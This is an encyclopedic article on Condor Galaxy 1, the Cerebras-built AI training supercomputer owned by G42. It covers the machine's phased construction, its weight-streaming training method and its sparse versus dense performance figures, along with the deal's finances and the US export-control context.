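# Condor Galaxy 1, the Cerebras–G42 AI supercomputer in Santa Clara

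## What Condor Galaxy 1 is and how it was built

Condor Galaxy 1 (CG-1) is a supercomputer for training artificial intelligence models, housed in a data centre in Santa Clara, California. It consists of 64 identical computers, called CS-2s, that can all work on the same model at once. The American chipmaker Cerebras built it with and for G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, and the two companies announced it on 20 July 2023 as the first of nine such machines. They gave its capacity as 4 exaflops, or 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, which is a theoretical peak rather than a measured speed. Only half of the 64 computers were running at the announcement, and the companies declared the machine complete in November 2023. Only two of the other eight machines seem to have appeared under their planned names.

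G42 commissioned CG-1 at a reported price of about $100 million, and Cerebras Systems operates it. Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, next to Santa Clara, designs AI processors, builds the computers that power and cool them, and writes the software that joins those computers into clusters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024). In 2023 it was a start-up trying to win customers from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) dominate AI training. It has since gone public, issuing the prospectus for its share sale on 13 May 2026 (Cerebras, 2026). G42, formally Group 42 Holding, applies AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and aviation. It has a cloud-computing arm and works with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on research.

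### The chip and the computer around it

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart, but Cerebras makes one processor out of the whole wafer. Its second-generation Wafer-Scale Engine, the WSE-2, is a square of silicon about 8.5 inches on a side, with 2.6 trillion transistors and 850,000 processing cores, according to Data Center Frontier's *Cerebras and G42 Introduce First Piece of a Distributed AI Supercomputing Cloud* (2023). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the chip, which also has 40 gigabytes of fast memory beside the cores.

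Training a neural network takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and the results have to move constantly between cores and memory. In a GPU cluster, much of that movement runs over links between separate chips. Cerebras made the WSE-2 so large to keep far more of it on one piece of silicon.

A processor of this size doesn't fit in an ordinary server, so Cerebras builds a computer, the CS-2, around each one. The CS-2 houses a single WSE-2, powers and cools it, and connects it to a network. It fits in a standard rack and draws about 30 kilowatts. Data Center Frontier treated that as a modest figure that makes installation easier, but Nautilus Data Technologies' *The Future of AI Looks Pretty Cool* presented such power density as more than most data centres can handle. Nautilus sold cooling and had already rented space to Cerebras at another site. At 30 kilowatts each, 64 CS-2s draw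 about 1.9 megawatts, not counting the conventional servers around them.

Cerebras installed CG-1 in Colovore's building in Santa Clara. Colovore is a colocation company, whose customers bring their own hardware and rent space, power and cooling. The blog post *New Cerebras A.I. Supercomputer Becomes Operational*, by apicciano, which reproduces part of a July 2023 New York Times report, describes the site as a cavernous room in a one-storey building, with machines six and a half feet tall whirring behind white cabinets.

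### Andromeda, the 16-system forerunner

Cerebras had already built a cluster in the same building. On 14 November 2022, it unveiled Andromeda, which had 16 CS-2s in 16 racks at Colovore and an advertised capacity of just over 1 exaflop (Cerebras, 2022). Staff had assembled the 16 systems in three days. Reuters' *Silicon Valley chip startup Cerebras unveils AI supercomputer* quoted Andrew Feldman, Cerebras' chief executive, as saying Andromeda cost under $35 million, and reported that Cerebras owned the machine and let companies and researchers use it remotely.

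Andromeda mattered for CG-1 because it tested whether adding CS-2s shortens training almost in proportion, as a larger cluster would require. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran a genetics model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 systems, and measured 15.87 times the throughput of one system when using all 16. The figure comes from a customer's statement in Cerebras's own press release, so it is a favourable example, but it was measured on a real workload. Cerebras then used the cluster to train a family of seven language models. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), the paper on those models, also reports linear scaling up to 16 systems, but neither test extended to the 64 systems in CG-1.

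CG-1 took over Andromeda's design and repeated it. The trade journalist Flaherty, in *Cerebras delivers 4exaFLOP AI supercomputer*, called the older cluster the reference design for what followed, and the published numbers bear this out almost to the last digit:

| | Andromeda, November 2022 | CG-1 at its announcement, July 2023 | CG-1 as completed, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-2 systems | 16 | 32 | 64 |
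| WSE-2 cores, at 850,000 each | 13.6 million | 27.2 million | 54.4 million |
| AMD processor cores | 18,176 | 36,352 | 72,704 |
| Advertised capacity | 1 exaflop | 2 exaflops | 4 exaflops |

### Half a machine in July, a whole one in November

The announcement did not mention what the middle column shows. On 20 July 2023, Cerebras (2023) wrote in the present tense that CG-1 "links 64 Cerebras CS-2 systems together" and has 4 exaflops, and that customers could have access immediately. G42's version of the release was slightly more cautious in saying that CG-1 "will deliver" 4 exaflops, but just as definite elsewhere. A reader of either version would have concluded that the full machine existed.

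Only the first phase of Condor Galaxy 1 was running at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023). It filled 32 racks, twice as many as Andromeda, and was due to double "in the coming weeks". Flaherty also reported 32 CS-2s and 2 exaflops, but gave a later date for the second half, the fourth quarter of 2023. According to the New York Times report, the first half had started operating only in June.

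As of 6 September, customers still had access to 2 exaflops, and a second set of 32 systems was due in the same data centre by the end of the year, according to Data Center Frontier. Feldman named the supply of wafer-scale processors from TSMC as the biggest bottleneck in adding systems. Assembly was evidently not the cause of the delay, since Cerebras said it took ten days from the start of installation to the first training run.

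G42 and Cerebras announced on 15 November 2023 that they had finished CG-1 and broken ground on a second machine, CG-2, in a joint press release that Industry Today reprinted under that date as *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* (2023). The "coming weeks" turned out to be 17 weeks, but completion still met the fourth-quarter schedule. The companies did not say exactly when the second 32 systems began work, but it was between early September and mid-November.

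The gap matters for any claim about what CG-1 did in its first months. For instance, *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the paper on the Arabic language model Jais, came out in August 2023, when CG-1 had at most 32 systems, and reports that the final training run used 16 of them. Data Center Dynamics, in a later article on another Cerebras site, wrongly said CG-1 went live in 2021, before even Andromeda existed.

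### The specification

The specification Cerebras published in July 2023 therefore described the finished design. Its figure of 54 million cores is 64 times 850,000, rounded down. These small cores on the wafers do the arithmetic of training and are not comparable one for one with the cores of a GPU or an ordinary processor.

The 72,704 AMD cores are ordinary processor cores in conventional servers around the CS-2s. They manage the cluster and supply the CS-2s with training data. SiliconANGLE gave the July total as 36,352 processors, but that figure is the number of cores. Andromeda had 284 AMD processors with 64 cores each, or 18,176 cores. CG-1 has exactly four times as many cores, which makes 1,136 processors.

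Cerebras put the cluster's internal bandwidth, the combined rate at which its network can carry data, at 388 terabits per second. Flaherty and Data Center Frontier reported 386. Four times Andromeda's 96.8 terabits per second would be 387.2, so the difference looks like rounding.

The figure of 82 terabytes of memory comes from the trade press and also appears on Cerebras's website. The 64 wafers together hold only about 2.6 terabytes (64 times 40 gigabytes), so nearly all of the 82 terabytes must be outside the CS-2s. This is by design. Cerebras stores a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, in a separate memory service and sends them to the wafers as needed. This arrangement allowed Cerebras to advertise standard support for models of up to 600 billion parameters, even though a model of that size would not fit on one wafer.

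Cerebras also mentioned models of up to 100 trillion parameters, but that figure applies to "extendable configurations", not the machine as built. The last feature it listed was native support for training on sequences of up to 50,000 tokens, the word pieces a language model divides text into.

### What became of the other eight

In July 2023, Cerebras and G42 planned CG-1 as one of nine machines in the Condor Galaxy network. Each machine would have 64 CS-2s, for a total of 576, and the network would reach a combined 36 exaflops by the end of 2024. The next two machines would be built in the United States. In two versions of the same press release, G42 promised them by the end of 2023 and Cerebras promised them in early 2024. Shilov (2023) reported in *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers* that the remaining six would follow during 2024 at sites around the world.

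Neither of the next two machines went to Austin, Texas, or Asheville, North Carolina, where SiliconANGLE had said they would be. Those locations were probably never firm. Data Center Frontier noted in September that Cerebras had announced no locations and that Asheville was reportedly only under consideration.

CG-2 went to California. The November 2023 release gave the state but not the town, and a March 2024 product announcement carried by TechPowerUp listed both CG-1 and CG-2 as deployed in the state. There is good evidence that CG-2 came into use, because *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a paper on how to order training data for language models, describes it as a working cluster of 64 CS-2s with a priority queue for jobs.

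CG-2's most likely location is Stockton, about 100 kilometres east of San Francisco Bay, where Nautilus runs a data centre on a floating barge and cools it with the surrounding water. In 2023 Nautilus signed a 2.5-megawatt agreement with Cerebras there and had 30-kilowatt racks ready within 60 days. Data Center Dynamics dated the deal to late that year, when work on CG-2 began, and 2.5 megawatts would comfortably power 64 CS-2s. But neither company has named CG-2 in connection with the lease, and Nautilus's own account, published after Cerebras released its next chip, refers only to the newer hardware.

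CG-3 is better documented and uses newer hardware. In March 2024 Cerebras (2024) announced that it would be built in Dallas with 64 CS-3s, each with twice the advertised capacity of its predecessor, the CS-2. That would give CG-3 8 exaflops and bring the network to 16. Cerebras again counted capacity before it was available, calling 16 exaflops the "current total" in a release about breaking ground on CG-3, which would not be available until the second quarter. In March 2025 Cerebras listed Santa Clara, Stockton and Dallas as its three data centres then online, without mentioning Condor Galaxy.

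There is no sign of CG-4 through CG-9. In the January 2026 version of its *Condor Galaxy* web page, Cerebras advertised "over 20 ExaFLOPs" for the network, which is somewhat more than the combined total of the three known machines but well short of the 36 exaFLOPs target. Cerebras did not explain the difference. The target had become technically easier to reach, since three more machines like CG-3 would have brought the total to 40 exaFLOPs.

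By 2025 Cerebras's priorities had shifted towards inference, which means running finished models for users. The data centres it listed that year were inference sites, and most of the new ones were joint operations with G42. By August 2026 Cerebras (2026) reported 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity under contract, about 300 times the power that CG-1's CS-2s draw, and a cloud business that had nearly quadrupled in a year. Neither company has said why the nine-machine plan was dropped, but a shift of money and hardware from training to inference would explain it.

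It is harder to establish whether CG-1 itself still runs. The latest evidence of its use is a paper from August 2026, *Jais 2*, by a team from the Abu Dhabi university, the company Inception and Cerebras. *Jais 2* reports that the team trained its new Arabic models on CG-1 and CG-2, with 64 CS-2s each. The team used Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, as one of its starting points for the design, so the training must have taken place between 2024 and the summer of 2026. CG-1 was therefore still doing substantial work, at full size, well after its completion.

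More recent evidence is weak but, if anything, suggests that CG-1 has been shut down. When Cerebras listed Santa Clara among its inference sites in 2025, it described the sites as a group as equipped with CS-3s and did not say whether the older systems at Colovore had stayed. The August 2026 version of Cerebras' *AI Supercomputers* page names CG-3 as the only installation and mentions CG-1 only in an old endorsement from AMD. Cerebras may simply have stopped advertising a three-year-old machine that it still uses, and there is no public confirmation that CG-1 is either running or shut down.

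## What "4 exaflops" measures and how 64 systems train one model

When all of CG-1 trains one model, every CS-2 runs the same model on different text, and a separate memory service sends out the parameters one layer at a time. Cerebras calls this method weight streaming. It makes a large cluster fairly simple to use, but ordinary training still runs far below 4 exaflops.

### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers, each with many weights, which make up nearly all of the model's parameters. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the layers and compares the model's prediction for every next token with the actual token. It then calculates each weight's gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error.

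Lie (2023), in *Inside the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Cluster*, a talk by Cerebras's chief hardware architect, describes how the cluster divides this work:

1. Conventional servers send each CS-2 a different share of the batch.
2. MemoryX, the memory service, sends out the weights of the first layer. SwarmX, the network between MemoryX and the CS-2s, delivers a copy to every CS-2.
3. Each CS-2 applies the layer to its own text and keeps the results, called activations, on the wafer. It doesn't keep the weights. The next layer follows, and so on to the last.
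4. The layers then pass through again in reverse order. Each CS-2 computes gradients from its own text and sends them back, and SwarmX adds them up on the way, so MemoryX receives one total instead of 64 versions.
5. MemoryX uses the total to update the weights, and the next step starts with the new ones.

MemoryX and SwarmX run on ordinary servers with 32-core processors, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Each SwarmX server can pass data to at most four others, so reaching 64 CS-2s takes a tree with three levels (4 × 4 × 4). Lie puts the count for a cluster of that size at 252 SwarmX servers and up to 768 MemoryX servers. The MemoryX servers also run the optimizer, which uses gradients to compute new weights, and store the running averages it needs for every weight.

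### Why the model stays whole, and what that costs

Weight streaming needs only data parallelism, in which every system trains the same model on its own part of the batch. GPU clusters use data parallelism too, but in its simplest form each GPU must hold the entire model. At 16 bits each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A100, and the gradients and optimizer values need more.

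Engineers therefore usually split the model as well. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Both add communication, and engineers have to find a division that keeps all the GPUs busy. Lie compared published training runs and found that engineers used tensor parallelism only within single servers and split the largest models mostly by pipeline parallelism, the most complex method.

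Lie was selling an alternative to GPUs, and GPU users have a third option called ZeRO, which spreads the stored weights and optimizer values over all the GPUs. Cerebras's announcement of *Jais 2* mentions it. In its fullest form, ZeRO collects each layer's weights just before the GPUs need them, which is similar to weight streaming without a separate store.

A CS-2 doesn't need this split because its wafer handles only one layer at a time. The larger Jais 2 model has 68 layers of about a billion weights each. A layer takes up roughly 2 gigabytes, which leaves most of the wafer's memory for activations.

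Cerebras staff used this simplicity when they trained BTLM, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, on CG-1. Other jobs had priority, so the team kept changing the number of CS-2s during the run. *BTLM-3B-8K* (Dey, Soboleva and colleagues, 2023) reports that this required no code changes. On a cluster that splits the model across GPUs, changing the number of GPUs can mean working out a new way to split it.

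Training this way requires a minimum batch size. Each CS-2 needs at least one sequence of text per step, and several to run efficiently, because sending the weights takes the same time regardless of how much text it processes. Lie's design gives each CS-2 twelve 100-gigabit links, which would take about 0.9 seconds to deliver the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the weights have to arrive twice per step. The calculations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens take a CS-2 nearly half a second at best, so with only one sequence per step it would be idle most of the time.

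The *Jais 2* team trained its 70-billion-parameter model with batches of 960 sequences, and later 1,920. On 64 systems, that is 15 sequences per system, and later 30. Even at its theoretical top speed, a wafer needs about 7 seconds to process 15 sequences, so the weights can arrive while it calculates.

A team can't keep enlarging the batch to suit the machine. More text per step gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain batch size the extra accuracy hardly improves the step, so most of the extra computing is wasted. The Jais 2 team doubled its batch only after analysing how noisy the gradients were.

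Using the whole machine for a single job is useful only if the model is large, because small models call for small batches. The smallest model in the *Cerebras-GPT* family had a batch of 120 sequences and ran on a single CS-2. Split across 64 systems, that batch would have given each fewer than two sequences. BTLM's second phase used a batch of 480 longer sequences, which doesn't divide evenly among 64 systems but would have given 15 to each of the 32 systems in CG-1 at the time.

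A CS-2's share of the batch has no matching upper limit. If the share is too large for the system's memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before updating the weights.

### What the 4 exaflops count

Cerebras's documents support two very different totals for CG-1. *Beyond Random Sampling* lists a peak of 62.5 "AI PetaFLOPs" for each CS-2 in the twin machine CG-2, and 64 CS-2s at that rate total exactly 4 exaflops. *Cerebras-GPT* lists the CS-2's peak as 7.5 petaflops at half precision (16-bit numbers). At that rate, 64 systems total 0.48 exaflops, less than an eighth of the advertised capacity.

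The two figures differ in how they treat sparsity, the presence of zeros in the data. The smaller figure is the dense peak, the highest theoretical rate when the chip carries out every multiplication. The larger is the sparse peak, which also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Lie's talk labels CG-1's 4 exaflops "Sparse AI compute" and lists Andromeda at 1 exaflop sparse and 120 petaflops dense, or 62.5 and 7.5 petaflops for each of its 16 systems.

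Readers of the CG-1 announcement had little chance of noticing this. When Cerebras launched Andromeda in 2022, it listed "AI compute" and "dense compute" side by side, which showed that they differed. The July 2023 release, as TechPowerUp reprinted it, described CG-1's capacity only as "4 exaFLOPs of 16 bit AI compute". The word "sparse" reappeared on Cerebras's website that September, in a guest post about the first Jais model (Jackson 2023, *Jais*).

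The credit is partly justified, because multiplying by zero gives zero and adding zero to a running total changes nothing, so a chip can skip the whole operation without affecting the result. Cerebras' *An AI chip with unprecedented performance to do the unimaginable* contrasts the WSE-2, which does this, with traditional GPUs, which carry out the needless work. But skipping operations doesn't make the WSE-2 calculate any faster. Its 850,000 cores run at 1.1 gigahertz, so 7.5 petaflops works out to four multiplications and four additions per core per clock cycle, or eight operations. The sparse peak would need about 67.

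The full credit for sparsity applies only if about 88% of the multiplications involve a zero and skipping them takes no time. Models that sparse are possible. Cerebras said in 2022 that it could train models more than 90% sparse without losing accuracy, and it had already advertised a tenfold speedup from sparse weights (Cerebras, 2021).

The best-known models from CG-1, BTLM and both generations of Jais, are ordinary dense models, in which hardly any weights are exactly zero. Jais 2 comes closest to being sparse, because it uses a function that turns all negative activations into zeros. The WSE-2 could skip some of the work that follows, but not attention or much of the rest, so the share of work skipped would stay well below 88%. The relevant ceiling for these models is therefore 0.48 exaflops. Outside analysts have also used the dense figure for the chip, including Gwennap in *Cerebras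 Dives Into WSE Architecture*.

Nvidia also advertises sparse figures, but sparsity raises them much less than it raises Cerebras's. The Next Platform put 500,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at about 1,000 exaflops with sparsity, or 2 petaflops each, and an H100's dense peak is about half that. CG-1 is therefore equivalent to about 2,000 H100s by sparse peak and about 480 by dense peak. A large AI cluster in 2026 has 100,000 GPUs or more, and even 100,000 H100s, now an old model, would have about 200 times CG-1's dense peak.

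Neither of CG-1's 16-bit figures can be compared with the scores on the TOP500, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Those scores are speeds measured while solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Neural networks tolerate the coarser rounding of 16-bit numbers, but many scientific simulations don't. 64-bit arithmetic also needs far more circuitry per operation.

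The confusion began with Andromeda, which uses the same chips as CG-1. Silicon UK's *Start-Up Cerebras Builds Massive AI Supercomputer* described both Andromeda and Frontier, a US government machine, as exascale systems, though it added that Frontier works at 64 bits and Andromeda at 16. VentureBeat's *Cerebras's Andromeda supercomputer has 13.5M cores* reported that Feldman told reporters Andromeda didn't qualify for the list for that reason.

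### From peak speed to training time

The choice of figure makes a large difference to anyone planning a training run. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token. Two are a multiplication and an addition on the way forward through the model, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. The larger Jais 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 2.2 trillion tokens:

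6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^12) ≈ 9 × 10^23 operations

This would take 2.7 days at 4 exaflops and 22 days at 0.48 exaflops. Cerebras's announcement of the model gives 2.6 trillion tokens, which would lengthen both times by almost a fifth. Both times assume that every wafer runs at its peak speed throughout, which doesn't happen in practice.

The first Jais model has 13 billion parameters. Jackson, then head of the G42 company Inception, wrote that training it on 395 billion tokens took about 22 days on 16 of CG-1's CS-2s. (The match with the 22 days above is a coincidence.) By the same rule, the run needed about 3 × 10^22 operations. Sixteen systems would finish them in under nine hours at the sparse peak and in three days at the dense peak. The actual run took about seven times as long as it would have at the dense peak, so each CS-2 averaged roughly 1 petaflop.

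This may slightly understate what the hardware can do. The 22 days might include pauses, and the rule leaves out part of the attention calculation, though that would add only a few per cent. The run was also an early one on a machine that had just started up.

An outside test of a single CS-2 gives a somewhat better result. In *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3-style models of six sizes on a machine at the University of Southern California. They measured the speed on a small amount of text and projected how long one pass through a full dataset of 211 million samples would take. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the projected time was 4,939 hours, or almost seven months.

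Applying the rule of six to the projections gives about 1.9 petaflops, a quarter of the dense peak, for the models with 6.7, 13 and 20 billion parameters. The figure is lower for smaller models, falling to 1.2 petaflops for the smallest.

| | Petaflops per CS-2 | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse peak | 62.5 | 833% |
| Dense peak | 7.5 | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one CS-2, 6.7 to 20 billion parameters | 1.9 | 25% |
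| First Jais model, 16 CS-2s in CG-1 | 1.0 | 14% |

The Southern California figure for a 13-billion-parameter model is nearly double the figure for Jais at the same size. Pauses in training would explain part of the gap, since the Southern California figure is projected from a short test that had none. Differences in software and model design could explain more of it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that GPUs reach 40% of their peak in large training runs. If that is right, the CS-2 probably used less of its dense peak than a well-run GPU cluster would. The wafer's fast memory doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic rather than memory traffic limited every GPT-3 model they tested at a batch size of 128. Only the 20-billion-parameter model slowed down at large batches, which they attributed to data transfer.

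The Jais 2 run would have taken about three months on 64 systems at a quarter of the dense peak, and more than five months at the first Jais model's rate. These estimates are rough because Cerebras may have improved its software between the two models, but they are far more realistic than 2.7 days.

### Does the speed grow with the number of systems?

Cerebras also claimed in its July 2023 announcement that CG-1's speed rises almost in proportion to the number of CS-2s, from 1 to 64. Only 32 systems were running then, so it can't have tested the full range on CG-1. In a 2021 talk, the company had promised near-linear scaling up to 192 systems, more than a year before it unveiled its 16-system cluster. Lie repeated the 192 figure in 2023.

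The published measurements cover at most 16 systems. *Cerebras-GPT* reports two kinds of test on Andromeda. In the first, the batch grew with the number of systems, so each CS-2 always had the same amount of work. Sixteen systems were between 14.5 and 15.9 times as fast as one, depending on the model. The best result, 15.87, came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with sequences of 10,000 tokens. Argonne National Laboratory's figure of 15.87 came from the same type of model with sequences of about the same length, so both figures probably come from a single measurement.

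The second test kept the batch size fixed while the number of systems rose from one to eight. This is closer to real training, where the model's needs determine the batch size. Training ran 7.8 or 7.9 times as fast for the two largest models but only 7.1 times as fast for the smallest, whose batch was too small to use eight wafers as fully as one.

A large model on 64 systems can avoid that problem. Fifteen Jais 2 sequences contain about 123,000 tokens, close to the 133,000 that each CS-2 processed at a time in the tests with the largest models. The network is the bigger unknown, because the Andromeda tests ran on sixteen systems, which need only two levels of the SwarmX tree, and so never used the third.

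*Jais 2* reports "close to a 64× speedup" on 64 systems, and *Beyond Random Sampling*, written by university researchers with no Cerebras co-authors, describes linear scaling up to 64 systems on CG-2. Neither paper gives timings, and Cerebras staff helped write *Jais 2*. The claim is still believable because scaling losses were small up to 16 systems and the design doesn't change beyond that. But a speedup only measures performance relative to one CS-2. With perfect scaling, 64 systems at the two working rates in the table would deliver between 0.06 and 0.12 exaflops.

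## Who owns, runs and uses the machine

G42 owns CG-1 and pays Cerebras to run it. The machine is housed in space rented from Colovore. Both Cerebras and G42 have sold computing time on Condor Galaxy. The reported price of about $100 million is believable only if it includes several years of hosting and operation.

The best evidence on the sale is the draft registration statement Cerebras submitted to US regulators in June 2024, before a planned stock-market listing. G42's dealings with Cerebras appear in management's discussion of the business. They are not in the section on related parties because G42 had only about 1% of the shares, and that section covers only directors, executives and holders of more than 5%.

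### How G42 became the owner

G42 first rented computing time from Cerebras through the cloud, in the second quarter of 2023. In the third quarter it ordered its first supercomputer, with 64 CS-2s, and Cerebras delivered it in the fourth. Cerebras doesn't name the machine in its description of the order, but the size and dates match CG-1. G42 then ordered two more machines for delivery in the first half of 2024, which fits the plans for CG-2 and CG-3.

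CG-1's first 32 systems were running by June 2023, before G42 placed the order. Cerebras records a hardware sale when the customer takes control, which happens on acceptance if Cerebras also installs and tests the hardware. So Cerebras probably still owned CG-1 in the summer of 2023, when developers released BTLM and the first Jais model. In 2023 Cerebras also moved $11.9 million of its own equipment into inventory for sale. That could include the first half of CG-1, though Cerebras doesn't identify the equipment in its accounts.

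Cerebras called the machine "on-premise", although it is about 13,000 kilometres from its owner's headquarters. In its filings, Cerebras uses the term for hardware that a customer buys, as opposed to computing time that a customer rents. The order for the machine also included space in a data centre, so G42 didn't need premises of its own.

The exact legal owner is uncertain because Cerebras uses "G42" for the parent company and its affiliates together. The buyer probably had an American billing address. Cerebras billed $77.7 million of its $78.7 million in 2023 revenue in the United States and $30,000 in Asia, so almost all of the $65.1 million from G42 must have been billed in the United States.

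### Landlord, operator and sellers

G42 seems to have obtained its space in Santa Clara through Cerebras, which most likely rents it from Colovore. G42's order came with a multi-year contract under which Cerebras supplied data-centre space and operational services. Cerebras had rented from Colovore since Andromeda, and it signed the Stockton lease itself in November 2023, five days before Cerebras and G42 announced the start of work on CG-2.

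Cerebras sells supercomputer operation as a service, along with software updates and customer support for one to three years at a time. G42 would find it hard to replace Cerebras as operator, because another operator would still need Cerebras's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the cores on a CS-2's wafer.

Cerebras sold computing time through its own cloud service and through the Condor Galaxy Cloud, which it described as owned by G42. Customers paid by time or by the number of models. This is how Cerebras could offer outsiders access to a machine it had sold. In its account of the relationship, Cerebras didn't say how the companies divided the machine's hours or the income from them.

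| Role | Who fills it | What Cerebras's account of the deal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the hardware | G42 or an affiliate, since late 2023 | The legal entity and the price |
| Landlord | Colovore | The rent and the length of the lease |
| Operator | Cerebras | The fee and the length of the contract |
| Seller of computing time | G42's cloud and Cerebras | The division of hours and income |

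### Does the $100 million price fit the accounts?

The reported price was four times Cerebras's 2022 revenue, which the company put at $24.6 million. It also exceeded the company's revenue of $78.7 million for 2023, the year of delivery. G42 accounted for $65.1 million of that, including the cloud time it had rented in the spring, so at least $35 million of the reported price was not included in 2023 revenue.

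Timing could explain most of the gap. Cerebras records all hardware revenue on handover but spreads service revenue over the life of the contract. It delivered the machine in the fourth quarter, so the 2023 accounts can include at most about three months of revenue from hosting and operating it under the multi-year contract.

The Stockton lease gives an idea of what such hosting costs. Cerebras agreed to pay $2.7 million for installation and, after five free months, $0.6 million a month for rent and power, rising to $0.7 million in the final year. That comes to about $25 million over 41 months, excluding metered electricity. If hosting CG-1 costs about the same, Cerebras's staff costs and profit could bring the total close to the missing $35 million.

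Advance payments explain less, because at the end of 2023 Cerebras held $19.2 million from all customers for goods and services it had not yet delivered. Even if G42 had paid all of that for CG-1, the total would reach only $84.3 million. A $300 million prepayment in May 2024 was for later machines.

A discount probably lowered the hardware price as well. Cerebras said a volume discount to one customer reduced its profit margin in 2023. It didn't name the customer, but G42 is the most likely candidate because it supplied 83% of revenue and ordered 64 systems at once.

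Cerebras's hardware revenue from all customers in 2023 was $57.1 million, according to its accounts. Even if all of it came from CG-1, G42 paid at most about $0.9 million for each of the 64 CS-2s and its share of the supporting equipment. The reported $100 million works out to almost $1.6 million per CS-2.

Cerebras's hardware cost $45.6 million to supply, which left a gross margin of 20%, compared with 68% on services. CG-1 was therefore worth more to Cerebras as a large first order that would bring years of service income than as a source of immediate profit.

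### A customer that became almost the whole business

Within a year, the order made Cerebras dependent on G42 for most of its revenue. In 2022, no customer supplied more than 17% of Cerebras's revenue. G42 supplied 83% in 2023 and, according to the public version of the registration statement, 87% in the first half of 2024. Cerebras warned investors that any fall in G42's demand, or any new legal restriction on G42, would harm the company.

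G42 was also becoming Cerebras's main source of cash. In April 2024 G42 agreed to order at least $300 million of further supercomputers, and it prepaid that sum in May. Cerebras could use the money only to pay the suppliers who made the hardware. If G42 didn't place the orders, it could reclaim whatever Cerebras hadn't spent and take over the rights to parts bought with the rest. For comparison, Cerebras had $152.4 million in cash and investments at the end of 2023, after losing $127.2 million that year.

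In May 2024 G42 also agreed to buy 22.9 million new Cerebras shares for $335 million, or $14.66 each. That was just over half the $27.74 a share it had paid in 2021 for its original stake, which cost about $40 million. G42 could also earn the right to buy more shares at a 17.5% discount if it placed a single order of over $500 million. The purchase would have raised G42's stake from about 1% to 16%, based on the share count at the end of 2023 plus the planned new shares, and excluding employees' stock options.

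The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that checks foreign investments for national security risks, reviewed G42's purchase of Cerebras shares, which was separate from its purchase of CG-1. The companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares and argued that CFIUS had no authority over those. The review still delayed the listing, and Cerebras announced clearance only in March 2025.

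Cerebras then raised $1.1 billion from private investors and withdrew its listing application in October 2025. It revived its plan to list the following spring, and its prospectus offered 30 million shares at $185 each, a total of $5.55 billion (Cerebras, 2026).

G42 almost certainly never completed the $335 million purchase, despite the clearance. It was due to receive 22.9 million new preferred shares. Cerebras had 77.0 million preferred shares at the end of 2023, and its quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 82.9 million for March 2025, an increase of only 5.9 million.

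The accounts also rule out a later purchase. Cerebras's preferred stock grew by $1.08 billion during the rest of 2025, which matches the $1.1 billion fundraising after costs. The only preferred shares issued in the first quarter of 2026 sold for about $89 each, six times G42's agreed price. At the listing price, the shares G42 had planned to buy for $335 million would have been worth $4.2 billion.

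Press reports conflict on whether G42 still has its original 1.4 million shares. If it kept them all, they made up about 0.6% of Cerebras's shares in June 2026, which is too small a stake to give G42 much influence as a shareholder.

G42's influence as a customer has lasted longer. Its share of Cerebras's revenue fell to 24% in 2025, but another 62% came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is also in Abu Dhabi and is a developer of Jais. Together they supplied 86%, almost exactly G42's own share in early 2024.

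The balance should change as newer contracts take effect. In January 2026, Cerebras announced a deal with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, about 200 times the reported price of CG-1. But Cerebras still listed G42 and the university among the customers it needed to keep.

### A foreign-owned machine on American soil

In October 2023, a month before CG-1 was complete, the US Commerce Department expanded its export licence requirements for advanced chips. According to Cerebras, the new rules covered some components of its products and applied to exports to the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras didn't need an export licence to install CG-1's 64 systems in Santa Clara, but it would have needed one to ship them to Abu Dhabi.

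G42's nationality didn't change this. The October rules covered exports to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Emirates were in a different group of countries, for which the rules depended on where the hardware was going.

Remote use was the larger gap in the export rules, because an engineer in Abu Dhabi could send a training job to Santa Clara and download the finished model without any chip crossing a border. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is a service, which the rules on exporting goods and technology don't generally cover. Ordinary use of the machine therefore didn't require a licence, though a user who downloaded controlled software or technical data could still need one.

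US sanctions prohibit American companies from supplying services, as well as goods, to sanctioned people and embargoed countries, so Cerebras couldn't lawfully provide them with remote computing time. US law also restricts Americans from knowingly helping with certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence work. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for such purposes on behalf of a Chinese organisation.

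In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. The House of Representatives passed a more direct measure that September, a bill that would have let the department control remote access to advanced chips in the same way as exports, but it didn't become law in that Congress.

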